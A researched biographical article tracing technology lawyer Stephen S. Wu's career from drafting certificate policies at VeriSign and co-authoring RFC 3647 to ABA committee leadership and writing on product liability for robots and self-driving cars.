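# Stephen S. Wu: career of a technology lawyer, from internet security to robotics and AI law

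## Legal training and security policy at VeriSign, 1985-2003

Stephen S. Wu is a lawyer in San Jose, California, and a shareholder in Silicon Valley Law Group, where he advises companies on artificial intelligence, robotics, automated vehicles, data security and privacy. He first worked on the rules for proving identity on the internet and later became an early practitioner of robotics and AI law. In both fields, lawyers had to divide up responsibility for a new technology while the law was unsettled, and his career can show what one lawyer took from the first field into the second.

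### Training and first posts

Wu earned a bachelor's degree from the University of Pittsburgh in 1985 and a law degree from Harvard in 1988, according to his profile at INBLF, a network of boutique law firms. From 1988 to 1990 he was a law clerk to Judge Joseph P. Kinneary of the federal trial court for the Southern District of Ohio. He then practised intellectual property law, commercial litigation and technology licensing at two international firms, Jones Day and what is now K&L Gates. *Wu, Stephen*, an undated profile from the American Intellectual Property Law Association (AIPLA), lists the clerkship and both firms but doesn't give the years he worked at either firm.

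Lawyers commonly supply such profiles themselves, but his bar admissions are consistent with this account. The lawyer directory entries Martindale's *Stephen Si-Siu Wu* and Avvo's *Stephen Si-Siu Wu* both list admissions in New York and Ohio in 1989, Pennsylvania in 1990, Massachusetts in 1998 and California in 1999. The last two came during his time at VeriSign, an internet security company with its headquarters in Mountain View, California, and its policy department in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

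American lawyers need a licence from each state in which they practise, but membership of the American Bar Association (ABA) is voluntary. The ABA is the largest voluntary association of lawyers in the United States, with sections and committees for each field of law. It publishes guidelines and books and runs courses. Its guidelines are not binding unless a court, a legislature or a contract adopts them. In the 1990s the Information Security Committee, part of what was then the ABA's Section of Science and Technology, considered how the law should treat digital signatures. Wu's work at VeriSign was closely related to the committee's.

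### What a certification authority does

Secure transactions on the web depend on pairs of cryptographic keys. The holder keeps one key private and gives the other, the public key, to anyone who wants it. A stranger can use the public key to check a digital signature made with the private key, or to encrypt a message that only the holder can read. It can be checked mathematically that the two keys belong together, but not who owns them, so a thief could publish a key under the name of a bank.

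A digital certificate is an electronic record that ties a public key to a named person, organisation, device or site. A certification authority checks the applicant's identity, makes the record and signs it with its own key. A browser that already trusts the authority's key can then check the signature and accept the name. The certificate's holder is called the subscriber, and the person who acts on it is called the relying party. The whole system of keys, certificates, authorities and rules is a public key infrastructure, or PKI.

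The relying party never sees the identity check and has to trust that somebody did it properly. An authority therefore writes a certification practice statement, which sets out how it issues, manages and revokes certificates. Auditors can check whether the authority follows the statement, and lawyers can cite it after something has gone wrong.

VeriSign was among the first companies to sell certificates to the public. Its backers included the security firm RSA, Visa International and Mitsubishi, and in January 1996 it demonstrated an online system for issuing certificates at a conference in San Francisco, according to the company history *VeriSign Inc*.

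### The work at VeriSign

Wu worked at VeriSign from 1997 to 2001, according to a later profile, *Stephen Wu*. He was the company's second in-house lawyer and, according to AIPLA, ran the team that managed its certificate policies and practice statements. Profiles are the only sources for his rank and his role with the team.

Wu did not start these documents; Michael Baum, VeriSign's vice president of practices and external affairs, was the primary author of its 1996 practice statement, according to the company's biography of him, *Michael Scott Baum*. Baum also chaired the ABA's Information Security Committee. In version 1.2 of the statement, published in May 1997 as the *VeriSign Certification Practice Statement*, VeriSign (1997) thanks the committee for its *Digital Signature Guidelines* and dozens of outside lawyers, engineers, auditors and managers for their comments on the text. The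 acknowledgements do not include Wu's name.

The ABA published the *Digital Signature Guidelines* in 1996, which gave the field its standard definition of a practice statement. In June 2001, the same committee released a public draft of the *PKI Assessment Guidelines*, with recommendations on what particular policies and statements should require. INBLF's profile of Wu lists "Public Key Infrastructure Guidelines" among the books he wrote or co-wrote. This is probably the same work, though the title differs and the profile is the only evidence that he contributed to it.

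### RFC 3647

Wu is credited as the last of five authors on a third document, *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate Policy and Certification Practices Framework* (2003), by Chokhani, Ford and colleagues. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, published it in November 2003 as number 3647 in its Requests for Comments (RFC) series. The paper is a guide for people who write certificate policies and practice statements, and is informational, not a standard. The IETF's entry for it shows that it replaced RFC 2527 and lists no successor.

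Two engineers, Santosh Chokhani and Warwick Ford, had written the earlier framework in 1999. Three lawyers, Randy Sabett, Charles Merrill and Wu, joined them for the revision. Ford worked at VeriSign and had written a book with Baum, and Merrill had commented on VeriSign's 1997 statement. The five authors thank Baum for "constant inspiration".

Wu seems to have moved from VeriSign to Infoliance, Inc. in the second half of 2001, which agrees with the profile. The framework's draft of 12 July 2001 lists his affiliation as VeriSign (Chokhani, Ford and colleagues, 2001), and the next draft, of 3 January 2002, lists it as Infoliance (Chokhani, Ford and colleagues, 2002). The final framework gives an address for Infoliance in Mountain View but does not describe its business. Wu evidently kept working on the subject, since Avvo lists two publications of his from 2002, *Digital Signatures* and *Risk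 Management for Consumer Internet Payments*.

Much of the framework explains how a certificate policy differs from a practice statement. Both cover the same topics, but a policy sets requirements for participants and usually applies to many authorities, while a practice statement explains in more detail how a single authority meets them. Chokhani and colleagues give the example of two imaginary policies written by the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body. The first, for routine email and browsing, would let any employee in an airline's directory get a certificate more or less automatically. The second, for payments and contracts between airlines, would require the keys to be kept in approved hardware, and employees might have to appear at the security office with a badge and sign an agreement. An airline that ran its own authority would use its practice statement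 to explain how its security office did this. A certificate can include the number of the policy that applies to it, so that software can reject certificates that are too weak for the purpose.

For either kind of document the framework offers one "set of provisions" under nine headings:

1. Introduction: who takes part, and which uses of the certificates are suitable or forbidden.
2. Publication and repository: what the authority must publish, where and how often.
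3. Identification and authentication: how it checks applicants.
4. Certificate life-cycle operational requirements: application, issue, renewal and revocation.
5. Facilities, management and operational controls: buildings, staff, logs and recovery from disaster.
6. Technical security controls: above all the making and guarding of keys.
7. Certificate, CRL and OCSP profile: the formats of certificates and of the two usual means of announcing that one is no longer good, a published list and an online query.
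8. Compliance audit: who inspects the authority, how often, and what follows from a failure.
9. Other business and legal matters: fees, insurance, privacy, warranties, limits on liability, disputes and the like.

Chokhani and colleagues advise writers to keep every heading and to write "no stipulation" under any heading for which they have no content. Readers can then tell whether an omission is deliberate, and can compare two authorities' documents heading by heading.

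IETF engineers and ABA members who had worked on the legal standing of digital signatures developed the ninth heading together. Most of its topics had been in the second chapter of the 1999 framework. The revision moved them to the end, in roughly the order of an ordinary software contract, and added some that any commercial lawyer would expect, such as termination of the document and assignment of rights. The revision does not record who wrote which part, so although the three lawyers may have shaped this section, none of it can safely be credited to Wu.

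A change between drafts shows a lawyer's caution. A practice statement is not automatically a contract, and usually binds people only if a separate agreement incorporates its terms by reference. In the July 2001 draft, such an agreement may "therefore bind" the parties. By January 2002, the wording was "therefore attempt to bind".

### An impostor's certificate

An example shows how the provisions work together. Suppose a fraudster obtains a certificate in the name of a well-known bookshop and sets up a copy of its website. A customer's browser accepts the certificate, and the customer pays the fraudster. What can the customer claim from the certification authority?

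The identity check falls under the third heading, in a part on initial identity validation. The authority explains there how an applicant proves possession of the private key and how it confirms that an organisation exists, for instance by inspecting its articles of incorporation. It also covers whether the person applying must appear in person, whether that person has authority to act for the organisation, and which certificate details are unverified. VeriSign's 1997 statement had a similar chapter, with parts on personal presence, third-party confirmation of business details, postal addresses and domain names. So the customer's lawyer would first ask whether the authority had followed its own procedure when the fraudster applied.

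How much the answer matters depends on what the authority promised, which is covered under the ninth heading. Chokhani and colleagues describe a strong and a weak form of this promise. In the strong form, the authority warrants that the information in the certificate is accurate, so a certificate issued to an impostor is a breach however careful the check was. In the weak form, it warrants only that the information is true to the best of its knowledge after a diligent check, so it is not in breach if a fraudster's forgeries are good enough to pass that check.

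VeriSign chose something close to the weak form. It promised to carry out the checks for the class of certificate in question and to issue certificates by its stated procedures. It disclaimed any warranty that the information was accurate, and any liability for negligence. If VeriSign had skipped a check, the customer would have had an argument. If the fraudster had passed every check, there would have been little to claim. (The company was about to introduce a protection plan, NetSure, with its own warranties for paying subscribers, and a relying party could come under the plan by buying a certificate.)

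VeriSign limited both the kinds of loss a claimant could recover and the amount, a distinction Chokhani and colleagues draw. It excluded indirect losses such as lost profits, and it set a ceiling for each certificate: $100 for Class 1, $5,000 for Class 2 and $100,000 for Class 3. The ceiling covered all claims from everyone who had relied on that certificate, and claims were to be paid in the order they were finally decided, unless a court ordered otherwise. If the false bookshop had used a Class 3 certificate to take $500 from each of 300 customers, the first 200 to win their claims would have used up the $100,000 and the other 100 would have received nothing. A Class 2 certificate's $5,000 would have covered only the first ten.

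VeriSign also promised to revoke a certificate promptly once it confirmed that issuing it had broken company procedures, and to publish the revocation. It made subscribers liable for false statements in their certificates, though this is of little use against someone who has used a false name and vanished.

The customer's consent is the weak point in this arrangement. VeriSign intended its practice statement to bind everyone who created, used or validated a certificate, but a person whose browser silently accepts one has probably never heard of the document. Chokhani and colleagues note that self-contained agreements are easier for consumers to review, and that in civil law countries an agreement that merely refers to a practice statement may not bind consumers to the statement's terms. An authority could therefore follow the framework in drafting a careful liability cap and still find that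 courts would not enforce it against the person most likely to sue.

Under a clause on hazardous activities in its 1997 statement, VeriSign did not design or authorise its certificates for control equipment in nuclear plants, air traffic control, weapons systems and other settings where a failure could directly kill or injure someone. The clause thus excluded physical injury by machines, a subject Wu took up in his writing a decade later.

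## Private practice, bar leadership and the first robotics committee, 2001-2012

Wu joined the ABA's Section of Science and Technology Law, or SciTech Section, in 1997, the year he started at VeriSign, and became the section's chair in 2010. In between, he left VeriSign, opened a law firm with partners, wrote books on security law and helped start an ABA committee on artificial intelligence and robotics.

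### Rising through the SciTech Section

The ABA formed the Section in 1974 as a forum for legal questions involving science and technology. The ABA says the Section's mission is to lead on emerging issues in this area, promote sound policy and public understanding, and help members develop professionally. Each committee covers one field, such as information security or technical standards.

According to INBLF's profile, Wu co-chaired the Information Security Committee from 2001 to 2004 and sat on the Section's governing Council from 2004 to 2007. The evidence for both posts comes from profiles of this kind, but his later positions are better documented. In September 2008, Benjamin Duranske, a lawyer who blogged about virtual worlds, called him the Section's current vice-chair in *New 3D Internet Law Site from SL Bar Association President-Elect Stephen Wu* (2008). The ABA's own magazine called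 him the incoming chair around May 2010, and he signed a letter as chair in February 2011.

These dates fit the Section's usual order of promotion. When William Baker later became its secretary, his firm, Potomac Law Group, announced that he was in line to become chair in three years. By autumn 2017, the Section's magazine, *SciTech Lawyer* (2017), listed him as chair-elect. If Wu followed the same pattern, he would have become secretary in 2007, as his term on the Council ended.

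The Section's chair serves for one year, leads the other officers and signs what the Section sends to government. No columns, programmes or resolutions from Wu's year as chair seem to be available online. The one clear document is a letter of February 2011, the ABA Section of Science & Technology Law's *Standardization Feedback for the National Science and Technology Council* (2011). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, had asked how effectively government bodies took part in setting technical standards.

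The Section urged the government to keep its policy of having agencies leave commercial standards to voluntary groups wherever possible. It also proposed that NIST run a public website listing the agencies involved in standards for fields such as the smart electricity grid, health information technology and cybersecurity, and what each agency required. It suggested that agencies work with industry on a checklist of patent problems that might stop anyone from using a standard, including whether a patent owner had already refused to license its patent on reasonable terms.

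The letter opens with a disclaimer that neither the ABA's House of Delegates nor its Board of Governors had approved the comments, which therefore represented only the Section's views. Jorge Contreras and Michele Herman, the co-chairs of the Section's Committee on Technical Standardization, signed the letter with Wu. They probably drafted it, since it draws on their committee's experience, so the letter is weak evidence of Wu's own opinions.

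### Cooke Kobrick & Wu

By August 2008 Wu was a partner in Cooke Kobrick & Wu, a law firm in Los Altos, California. A Chagrin Alumni profile from his time as chair describes him as a founding partner but doesn't give the firm's opening date. Wu described his practice in a statement he wrote when he ran for office in a bar association in 2008, which Duranske reprinted in *SL Bar Association 2008 Elections Conclude* (2008). He wrote that he handled software licences, internet law and other technology deals, and litigated over trade secrets, copyrights and trademarks. He called data protection and secure electronic commerce his "sweet spot" and did not mention robots. He also gave talks on electronic discovery, the exchange of computer records in a lawsuit.

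In the same statement Wu said he had co-written five books on data protection and secure commerce. Avvo gives dates for four. The two from 2002, on digital signatures and internet payments, are on subjects close to his earlier work at VeriSign. The ABA published the other two, *Information Security: A Legal, Business, and Technical Handbook* in 2004 and *Guide to HIPAA Security and the Law* in 2007. HIPAA is the federal law that, among other things, requires hospitals and health insurers to protect electronic patient records. By then Wu was writing for both specialists in online identity and ordinary organisations that held sensitive data. The fifth book is the one on public key infrastructure that INBLF lists.

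Later profiles credit Wu with seven books. His Santa Clara profile lists two more recent titles, a 2013 guide to managing employees' mobile devices and a 2016 second edition of the HIPAA guide, which the total probably counts as a separate book. Wu also taught technology law as a lecturer at Santa Clara University's law school, according to INBLF, which gives no dates.

### A bar association in Second Life

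Wu also specialised in virtual worlds in these years. In Second Life, an online world run by the San Francisco company Linden Lab, people act through animated figures called avatars and sell each other digital goods for a currency they can exchange for real money. Duranske had founded the SL Bar Association there for lawyers and legal scholars in late 2006, and by 2008 it had more than 100 active members. In August 2008 they elected Wu, whose avatar was called Legal Writer, as their third president. He was due to succeed David Naylor, a British lawyer, in January 2009.

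The SL Bar Association was a California nonprofit corporation. Its *SLBA Bylaws* (2009) defined its purpose as educating the public and the profession about legal issues arising from Second Life and promoting the rule of law there. Any Second Life resident could join for 500 Linden dollars a year. Members could meet in the virtual world, where ten made a quorum, and the association kept transcripts of those meetings.

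In September 2008 Wu gave a free seminar on trademarks at the SL Bar Association's virtual headquarters in Second Life, which California lawyers could count towards their compulsory training. The notice, which Duranske reprinted in *SL Bar Association Offers Free CLE Session in Second Life on Trademarks* (2008), called infringement "rampant" in Second Life. That month Wu also launched a website and blog for a practice in what he called 3D internet law.

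In May 2010, Wu gave a talk to educators in Second Life, which is reported in *Legal Jungle for Virtual Worlds?* (2010). The audience complained that Linden Lab's terms of service were too restrictive and that the company had changed them after people had signed up. Wu replied that Linden Lab could restrict users by contract, but only within limits. He said that unreasonable terms would be harder to enforce and that users might challenge them as unfair or deceptive trade practices. Some countries' laws, he added, might also make parts of an American company's contract unenforceable.

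VeriSign had faced much the same difficulty in binding users to its practice statement, so Wu's advice on virtual worlds was closer to his earlier work than the subject might suggest. It is not known how much of his income came from this advice. Chagrin Alumni ranks him among the world's leading practitioners in the area, but it reads like a tribute, and at the May talk Wu described his practice as intellectual property and commercial litigation. Chagrin Alumni also credits him with leading the legal team of CrisisCommons, a volunteer effort that built online tools for disaster relief after the earthquake in Haiti.

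### The AI and Robotics Committee

Wu's later profiles date the SciTech Section's Artificial Intelligence and Robotics Committee to 2007 but describe his role differently. He "co-founded" it according to RIMScast (2019), a podcast for risk managers, "helped found" it according to INBLF's *A Virtual ZOOM and RECORDED Program Schedule*, and "helped start" it according to a notice for a talk at Santa Clara Law. All three imply that there were other founders, but none names them. The RIMScast profile appeared twelve years after the committee's founding, and all three probably draw on biographies that Wu supplied.

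The claim has some support. If Wu rose by the usual steps, he became an officer of the Section around 2007 and was well placed to start a new committee. He seems to have done so more than once, since his Santa Clara profile also credits him with helping to found committees on the Internet of Things, big data and homeland security. A role in the robotics committee therefore doesn't show that he had already decided to make robots his field. His 2008 statement doesn't mention the committee, but he was addressing lawyers interested in virtual worlds and may have left it out as irrelevant.

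Firmer evidence begins in 2010 with Ryan Calo, then a fellow at Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society. Calo had organised a panel on robotics and the law with Dan Siciliano, also of Stanford, and had proposed a limited immunity for robot makers in *Robotics & The Law* (2009). In *BRIGHT IDEAS*, an interview from the spring of 2010, Citron reported that Calo would co-chair the ABA committee. Calo identified himself as co-chair in the first footnote of *Open Robotics* (2011), a law review article, and thanked Wu and five others for helping him think through its ideas. The footnote is minor evidence, but it is a dated record by someone other than Wu that places him in the early discussion of robot law.

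Richard Acello reported Wu's views on robots in *Robot Rules*, an ABA Journal article from about May 2010. Wu thought that society was ready to deal with the robots of the next five to ten years. He said product liability cases, in which injured people sue the makers and sellers of defective products, could become more common as people used more automated machines, a subject he returned to in his later writing. He cited a study predicting that half of all highway miles would be driven robotically by 2030. In the longer run, he speculated, robots might become more intelligent than people, and then "maybe they should have intellectual property rights".

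### Lawyers and technologists

Wu also wrote for the website of the RSA Conference, a large annual meeting of the computer security industry. The Information Security Committee he had co-chaired still meets the weekend before the conference, according to a 2025 notice on the Criminal Law Library Blog.

Wu wrote his undated post *Can Attorneys and Technology Professionals Work Together?* thirteen years after 1997, so in about 2010. In it he recalled that when he began to practise in 1988, he saw technologists only occasionally, as expert witnesses or litigation support staff. At VeriSign he learned security technology every day from the people who had invented it or were running it. He joined the SciTech Section at that time because it brought the two professions together. In 1997 its members wondered whether lawyers could come to understand technology well enough to serve their clients better,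 and hoped that technologists would learn to plan ahead and avoid legal trouble.

Thirteen years later, Wu thought the gulf was about as wide as before. Lawyers had more computers and portable devices, but he saw few of them gaining a deep understanding of their clients' technology. His example on the technologists' side was the JooJoo, a tablet computer that the blogger Michael Arrington had worked on with a group of developers. They had settled ownership through conversations and emails, without a formal contract, and Arrington sued when they fell out. Wu argued that a written agreement would have cost far less than the lawsuit.

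Wu gave no figures to support this impression. As a leader of the SciTech Section, he also had an interest in describing a problem that the Section could remedy, and he ended by recommending the Section. But he repeated the worry in his Second Life talk in May 2010, saying that lawyers had struggled with electronic discovery and digital evidence, and that rapid changes in technology might overwhelm the profession in future decades.

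### Who is liable for a hacked robot?

In another post for the conference, *Data Protection and Robotics Liability* (2010), Wu told security readers that he had started writing for "Robotics and the Law", a blog hosted by the Stanford center, where Calo also blogged. He guessed that many of his posts there would not interest them, but he saw one overlap with security, because the ABA committee was discussing whether a robot's manufacturer or software developer could be liable for failing to stop a hacker who made the robot "do bad things".

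Calo used a similar case in *Robot Rules*. A family rents a robot from a hospital to look after a grandmother. Neighbourhood children hack it, the robot menaces her, and she falls down the stairs. The blame might lie with the children, the hospital that released the robot, the manufacturer if the robot was easy to hack, or the family if they had failed to update the software. Calo had vandalism and harassment in mind. Wu added financial fraud, industrial espionage, stalking and invasion of privacy, all familiar to a data security lawyer.

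In 2010, Wu wrote, people associated hacking with servers, personal computers and mobile devices. Because "robots are, after all, computers", he argued that they would need similar security controls in future decades. In the short run, designers would have to build in protection against the attacks that other computers already suffered. He noted that people had raised the same concern about pacemakers and other medical devices.

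This is a sound argument for securing robots, but it doesn't settle who should pay when security fails. Calo stressed that a robot, unlike an ordinary computer, can injure someone directly. Under the economic-loss rule, someone whose word processor destroys a thesis can recover little from the software's maker, but a cancer patient who gets too much radiation from a computer-controlled machine can sue for the injury. Calo observed in *Open Robotics* that there had not yet been a test case on physical harm by a general-purpose robot. Such a case would be harder still if the robot had been hacked, because the maker could blame the hacker.

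The fake bookshop's customer was in a similar position, but VeriSign could at least invoke its liability cap. A robot's maker might have no contract with the person at the foot of the stairs.

Wu's 2010 post is the clearest dated evidence of his move from security to robotics. The claims about 2007 come from much later profiles, and his remarks in *Robot Rules* do not mention security. In the post, written under his own name, he applied a principle from security to robotics, but he did not explain why he had taken up robots. If the profiles are right, the committee was already about three years old, and security may have had nothing to do with his interest in it. He was also writing for a security audience, which gave him a reason to choose the one topic the two fields shared. A general interest in new technology, which his work on virtual worlds also suggests, would explain the move just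 as well, as would the hope of finding clients early.

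## Writing on liability for robots and self-driving cars, 2012-2020

From 2012, Wu wrote about how robot makers could deal with the product liability law they face when a robot injures someone with whom they have no contract. He concentrated on autonomous vehicles, which can drive themselves for all or part of a journey, and wrote for the vehicles' manufacturers and their lawyers.

In 2012 Wu published an article on unmanned vehicles and spoke at the Driverless Car Summit, an industry conference. The organisers asked the audience to name the main obstacle to putting autonomous vehicles on the road, and the top answer was "legal issues". Wu discusses the poll in *AI Product Liability Issues and Associated Risk Management*, an excerpt from his chapter in a 2019 ABA book. He concedes that it was unscientific and did not separate liability from compliance, but he suspects that liability was the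 bigger worry.

### The move to Silicon Valley Law Group

During these years Wu moved from Cooke Kobrick & Wu, where AIPLA lists him as a partner, to Silicon Valley Law Group. He had moved by 2015, when he gave an email address at the new firm in a book chapter. The profile *Stephen Wu*, which accompanies an August 2016 interview, describes him as "of counsel", a title American firms usually give to an experienced lawyer who is attached to the firm but doesn't own part of it. By April 2019, when he appeared on RIMScast, he was a shareholder, or part owner.

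The interview was about driverless cars, which he had just discussed on a panel at the ABA's annual meeting. The profile lists his work as information security, privacy, electronic discovery, records management and computer investigations, but doesn't mention vehicles or robots. He may have been writing about autonomous vehicles well before many clients paid him to advise on them. He had some experience with ordinary car cases, including one in which the plaintiff blamed an accident on weak metal in a tie rod, part of the steering.

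### What an injured person has to prove

The book chapter *Product Liability Issues in the U.S. and Associated Risk Management* (Wu, 2015) is his fullest account of the law. It begins with road accidents because American product liability law developed alongside the car. In the nineteenth century, an English court rejected a claim by a mail coach driver who was thrown from a badly maintained coach, because he had no contract with the contractor responsible for it. American courts later dropped that requirement. One upheld a verdict against Buick for a driver hurt when a wooden wheel collapsed, although he had bought the car from a retailer. In a later case against Chrysler, New Jersey's highest court also refused to let the company rely on a warranty disclaimer and a limit on liability. VeriSign had tried to protect itself with both kinds of terms in its practice statement, but a carmaker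 could not count on them.

Most product liability law is state law and varies between states, but an injured person usually has a choice of claims. The easiest to prove is strict liability, which makes a seller liable for a defective product without proof that anyone was careless. The plaintiff must show that the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when it left the seller, that it arrived without substantial change, and that the defect caused the injury. Negligence is harder to prove because the plaintiff must also show that the maker took less care than a reasonable person would. A third claim, breach of warranty, depends on a promise about the product, either made expressly by the seller or implied by law.

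Suppose an autonomous car fails to recognise a pedestrian and hits her. If the cause was a badly fitted sensor in that one car, she can claim a manufacturing defect. If it was poor recognition software used in every car of that model, she can claim a design defect. Wu expected design claims, and claims that makers had failed to give adequate warnings, to cause the most concern.

To decide whether a design is defective, some courts ask what an ordinary consumer would expect of the product, while others use a risk-utility test, weighing the design's dangers against its benefits. The pedestrian's lawyer would usually call an expert to describe a different design that would have prevented the accident. In some states the maker could answer that no safer design was technically possible when it sold the car.

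Carmakers often blame the driver, but Wu thought this defence would be much weaker when the car was driving itself, because a person who is not in control cannot have driven carelessly. The maker could still blame a pedestrian who darted into the road or an owner who tampered with the sensors. Wu also expected disputes about the moment when the car hands control back to a person, since a design that gives the driver too little warning may be defective.

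### Angry juries and the Ford Pinto

Wu had already presented his main argument in April 2013 at We Robot, a conference on robotics and law, in a paper called *Risk Management in Commercializing Robots*. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), he told the audience that product liability was the number one issue for robot makers and warned about angry jurors.

Wu reasons that autonomous vehicles may prevent many more crashes than they cause, but that they will certainly cause some that a human driver would have avoided, and the victims will sue. Jurors will then face a badly injured person while lawyers go through the maker's engineering and business decisions. If those decisions make the jurors angry, he argues, their only way to tell the company that its conduct was unacceptable is a very large award.

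He explains this with the Ford Pinto. A Pinto stalled as it joined a highway, and another car hit it from behind at 28 miles an hour. The Pinto's fuel tank ruptured and the car caught fire, killing the driver and severely burning her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw. By Wu's account, the jury heard that Ford knew rear-end crashes could split the tank and that an $11 part would have prevented the accident. Ford had put a value on each life likely to be lost, compared the total with the cost of fitting the part to every car, and left the part out.

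The jury awarded Grimshaw more than $2.5 million in compensatory damages, which pay for the harm, and $125 million in punitive damages, which punish the defendant and deter others. A court later cut the punitive award to $3.5 million.

Wu thinks the jury was angry that the part was so cheap and that Ford had put a price on life at all. The second reason is awkward even for an honest manufacturer. Under a risk-utility test, its lawyers may have to defend a design by showing that the alternative cost too much for the safety it added, which is uncomfortably close to Ford's calculation. Someone at We Robot asked a related question about companies that release cars knowing that some people will die in them. Wu replied that makers would emphasise the number of lives saved, which is a good answer for a legislator or regulator but harder to make to a jury considering a single victim.

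The evidence for the anger theory is also fairly thin. Wu relies largely on a 2004 article by Robert Minick and Dorothy Kagehiro in *For the Defense*, a magazine for defence lawyers, and illustrates the theory with cases that are famous because the verdicts were huge. His other main example is a $253.5 million verdict against the drug company Merck over its painkiller Vioxx. An appeals court overturned that verdict, and neither company had to pay anything close to what its jury had awarded.

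Wu acknowledged this and turned to two carmakers that did pay. Toyota faced claims that its cars accelerated without warning, and an Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million in total to a driver and the family of a passenger who died, after an expert criticised the software. The parties settled before the jury could consider punitive damages. Toyota's other payments listed by Wu came to about $2.9 billion, but they covered owners' financial losses, a criminal case, shareholders' claims and fines. General Motors spent nearly $4 billion in one year on recalls, many of them for a faulty ignition switch. According to an earlier internal email, a sturdier switch would cost 90 cents more and save only 10 to 15 cents in warranty claims.

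These cases suggest that the risk extends beyond juries, because a company that knows of a cheap remedy and does nothing may pay far more to regulators, prosecutors and its own customers than to the people it injured.

### Preparing the defence during design

Wu's advice was to begin the defence years before any accident. In design meetings, he suggested, engineers should imagine themselves in a courtroom after a catastrophic crash, explaining the choice they are about to make. He hoped they would build safer cars as a result, and that the company would have a truthful story to tell if a car crashed anyway. His specific remedies were these:

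- **Risk analysis.** The maker works out what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much harm it would do, then changes the design, starting with the most serious risks.
- **Standards.** Engineers follow published standards, such as ISO 26262 for the safety of electronic systems and software in cars. Because jurors may suspect that an industry has set its own bar too low, Wu advised makers to go beyond the minimum.
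- **Insurance.** An insurer takes on the cost of lawyers, settlements and judgments. With no accident history to work from, it would probably begin with tailor-made policies and look to similar conventional products for a guide to losses.
- **Industry cooperation.** Competitors write standards together, share information about safety and use their joint buying power to get safer components, within the limits of antitrust law.
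- **Preparation for trial.** Lawyers consult jury specialists, find experts who can teach jurors the technology and share briefs with other defence lawyers.
- **Records.** The company keeps documents from the design process, so that jurors need not rely on what a witness says years later.

Readers of Wu's HIPAA guide would have been familiar with risk analysis, since HIPAA's rules require it. Standards and records together resemble a certification authority's practice statement and audits. Groups that share information about threats are also common in security. Jury consultants and defence experts come from ordinary litigation.

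Wu didn't claim the method was new. When the We Robot audience asked what was specific to robots, he and Julie Martin, who commented on his paper, agreed that the general questions were not unique to robotics. But he said robot makers might be paying too little attention to hacking, privacy and weaknesses in their supply chains.

The advice on records carries a risk, because a careful archive would preserve an embarrassing email along with the safety tests. Internal documents did much to hurt the companies in the Vioxx and General Motors cases. Wu partly addressed this in 2019, when he wrote that destroying every design document of a certain age could be as bad as keeping too many. He advised companies to archive "the right documents", but the selection itself may look suspicious if a company makes it with a jury in mind.

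### One defect in a whole fleet

The 2015 chapter lists security vulnerabilities among possible software defects. By 2019, Wu was putting them near the start of his argument. He wrote that a single defect or cyberattack might affect every copy of a robot, or an entire fleet, and cause accidents across the country at once. He imagined regional centres directing all the autonomous vehicles in a city such as New York, and a sudden fault making them all crash at the same time. He thought the deaths and damage could easily exceed those of the attacks of September 11, 2001.

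Wu's security background matters most to his liability writing here. Networked vehicles can fail together, unlike Ford Pintos, which shared a dangerous fuel tank but each burned only if another car hit it. Digital certificates can also fail together, because anyone who stole a certification authority's signing key could forge as many certificates as they liked.

The scenario also weakens the case for insurance, one of Wu's remedies. He had studied insurance for new machines in some detail, and in 2014 he and three others wrote a We Robot paper on liability and insurance for commercial drones. Motor insurers can afford to pay for crashes because most crashes are unrelated, so the premiums of many drivers cover the losses of a few. If a whole fleet crashes in one afternoon, the claims arrive together, and past losses from conventional cars are little help in estimating how large they might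 be.

### The car that swerves

In his next article, *Autonomous vehicles, trolley problems, and the law*, Wu (2020) considers a car that works exactly as its manufacturer intended. In the philosophers' trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Wu supposes that a manufacturer designs its car to make a similar choice. The car is about to hit a large group, steers away and hits a single person, who sues the manufacturer. Wu believes the manufacturer could be liable.

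He had touched on the problem in 2015, using the example of a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. If a programmer has decided in advance which rider the car will hit, that decision is part of the design, and the injured rider can claim that it is a defect. Wu thought that product liability law in some states might let a maker build an ethical choice into a car without being liable for it, but that the maker would still be exposed in other states. A court that weighs risk against utility might accept, for instance, that the design saves more people than it harms.

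Wu then considered three traditional defences and concluded that none of them gives effective protection. The ordinary form of each shows how poorly it fits a programmed car:

- **Necessity** can excuse someone who does harm in order to prevent a greater harm. The standard examples involve property, such as pulling down a house to stop a fire from spreading. It is much harder to use against an innocent person whose body the defendant chose to put in danger.
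- **Defence of self** allows reasonable force against an attacker. The lone pedestrian has attacked nobody, and the manufacturer is not the one in danger.
- **Sudden emergency** makes allowance for a person who has to act with no time to think. A driver may have half a second, but the manufacturer's engineers made their choice long before the crash and had time to discuss it.

Wu found that under existing law, a maker minimises its legal risk by designing the car to avoid as many collisions as possible. A maker that believes sparing the group is right therefore has a legal reason not to program the car to do so. He concluded that only special legislation or regulation could effectively protect such a maker.

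His earlier advice is of little help in the trolley case. A record of careful deliberation is useful when it shows engineers trying to prevent accidents, but here it would show them deciding whom to hit. A plaintiff's lawyer could use that record in the same way as Ford's calculation.

Other product liability lawyers, writing on the blog of the law firm ArentFox Schiff, doubt that the problem will come up in this form. They object that trolley problems assume certainty, while a real car's software cannot know that a particular collision would be fatal. They advise makers to keep building cars that maximise safety for all travellers, which in practice is close to Wu's own advice under current law. Their objection suggests that such cases will be rarer, but a maker that programs a preference based on probabilities could still be sued by the person it disfavoured.

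Germany passed a law on autonomous driving in 2021, after a national ethics commission had examined such dilemmas. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, refers to the law's "(non-)regulation" of them, so a special statute may not settle the question Wu wanted legislators to answer.

### Immunity or existing law

Calo had asked for legislation in 2009 for a different reason. He feared that lawsuits would stop companies from building versatile personal robots. He modeled his proposal on Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for most of what their users do. A maker would not be liable merely because its robot could do many things. For example, the company would not be liable if a teenager reprogrammed the household robot to menace his sister. Calo also suggested considering immunity for harm that a safety feature causes.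 He opposed total immunity and accepted that the threat of lawsuits helps keep designers careful.

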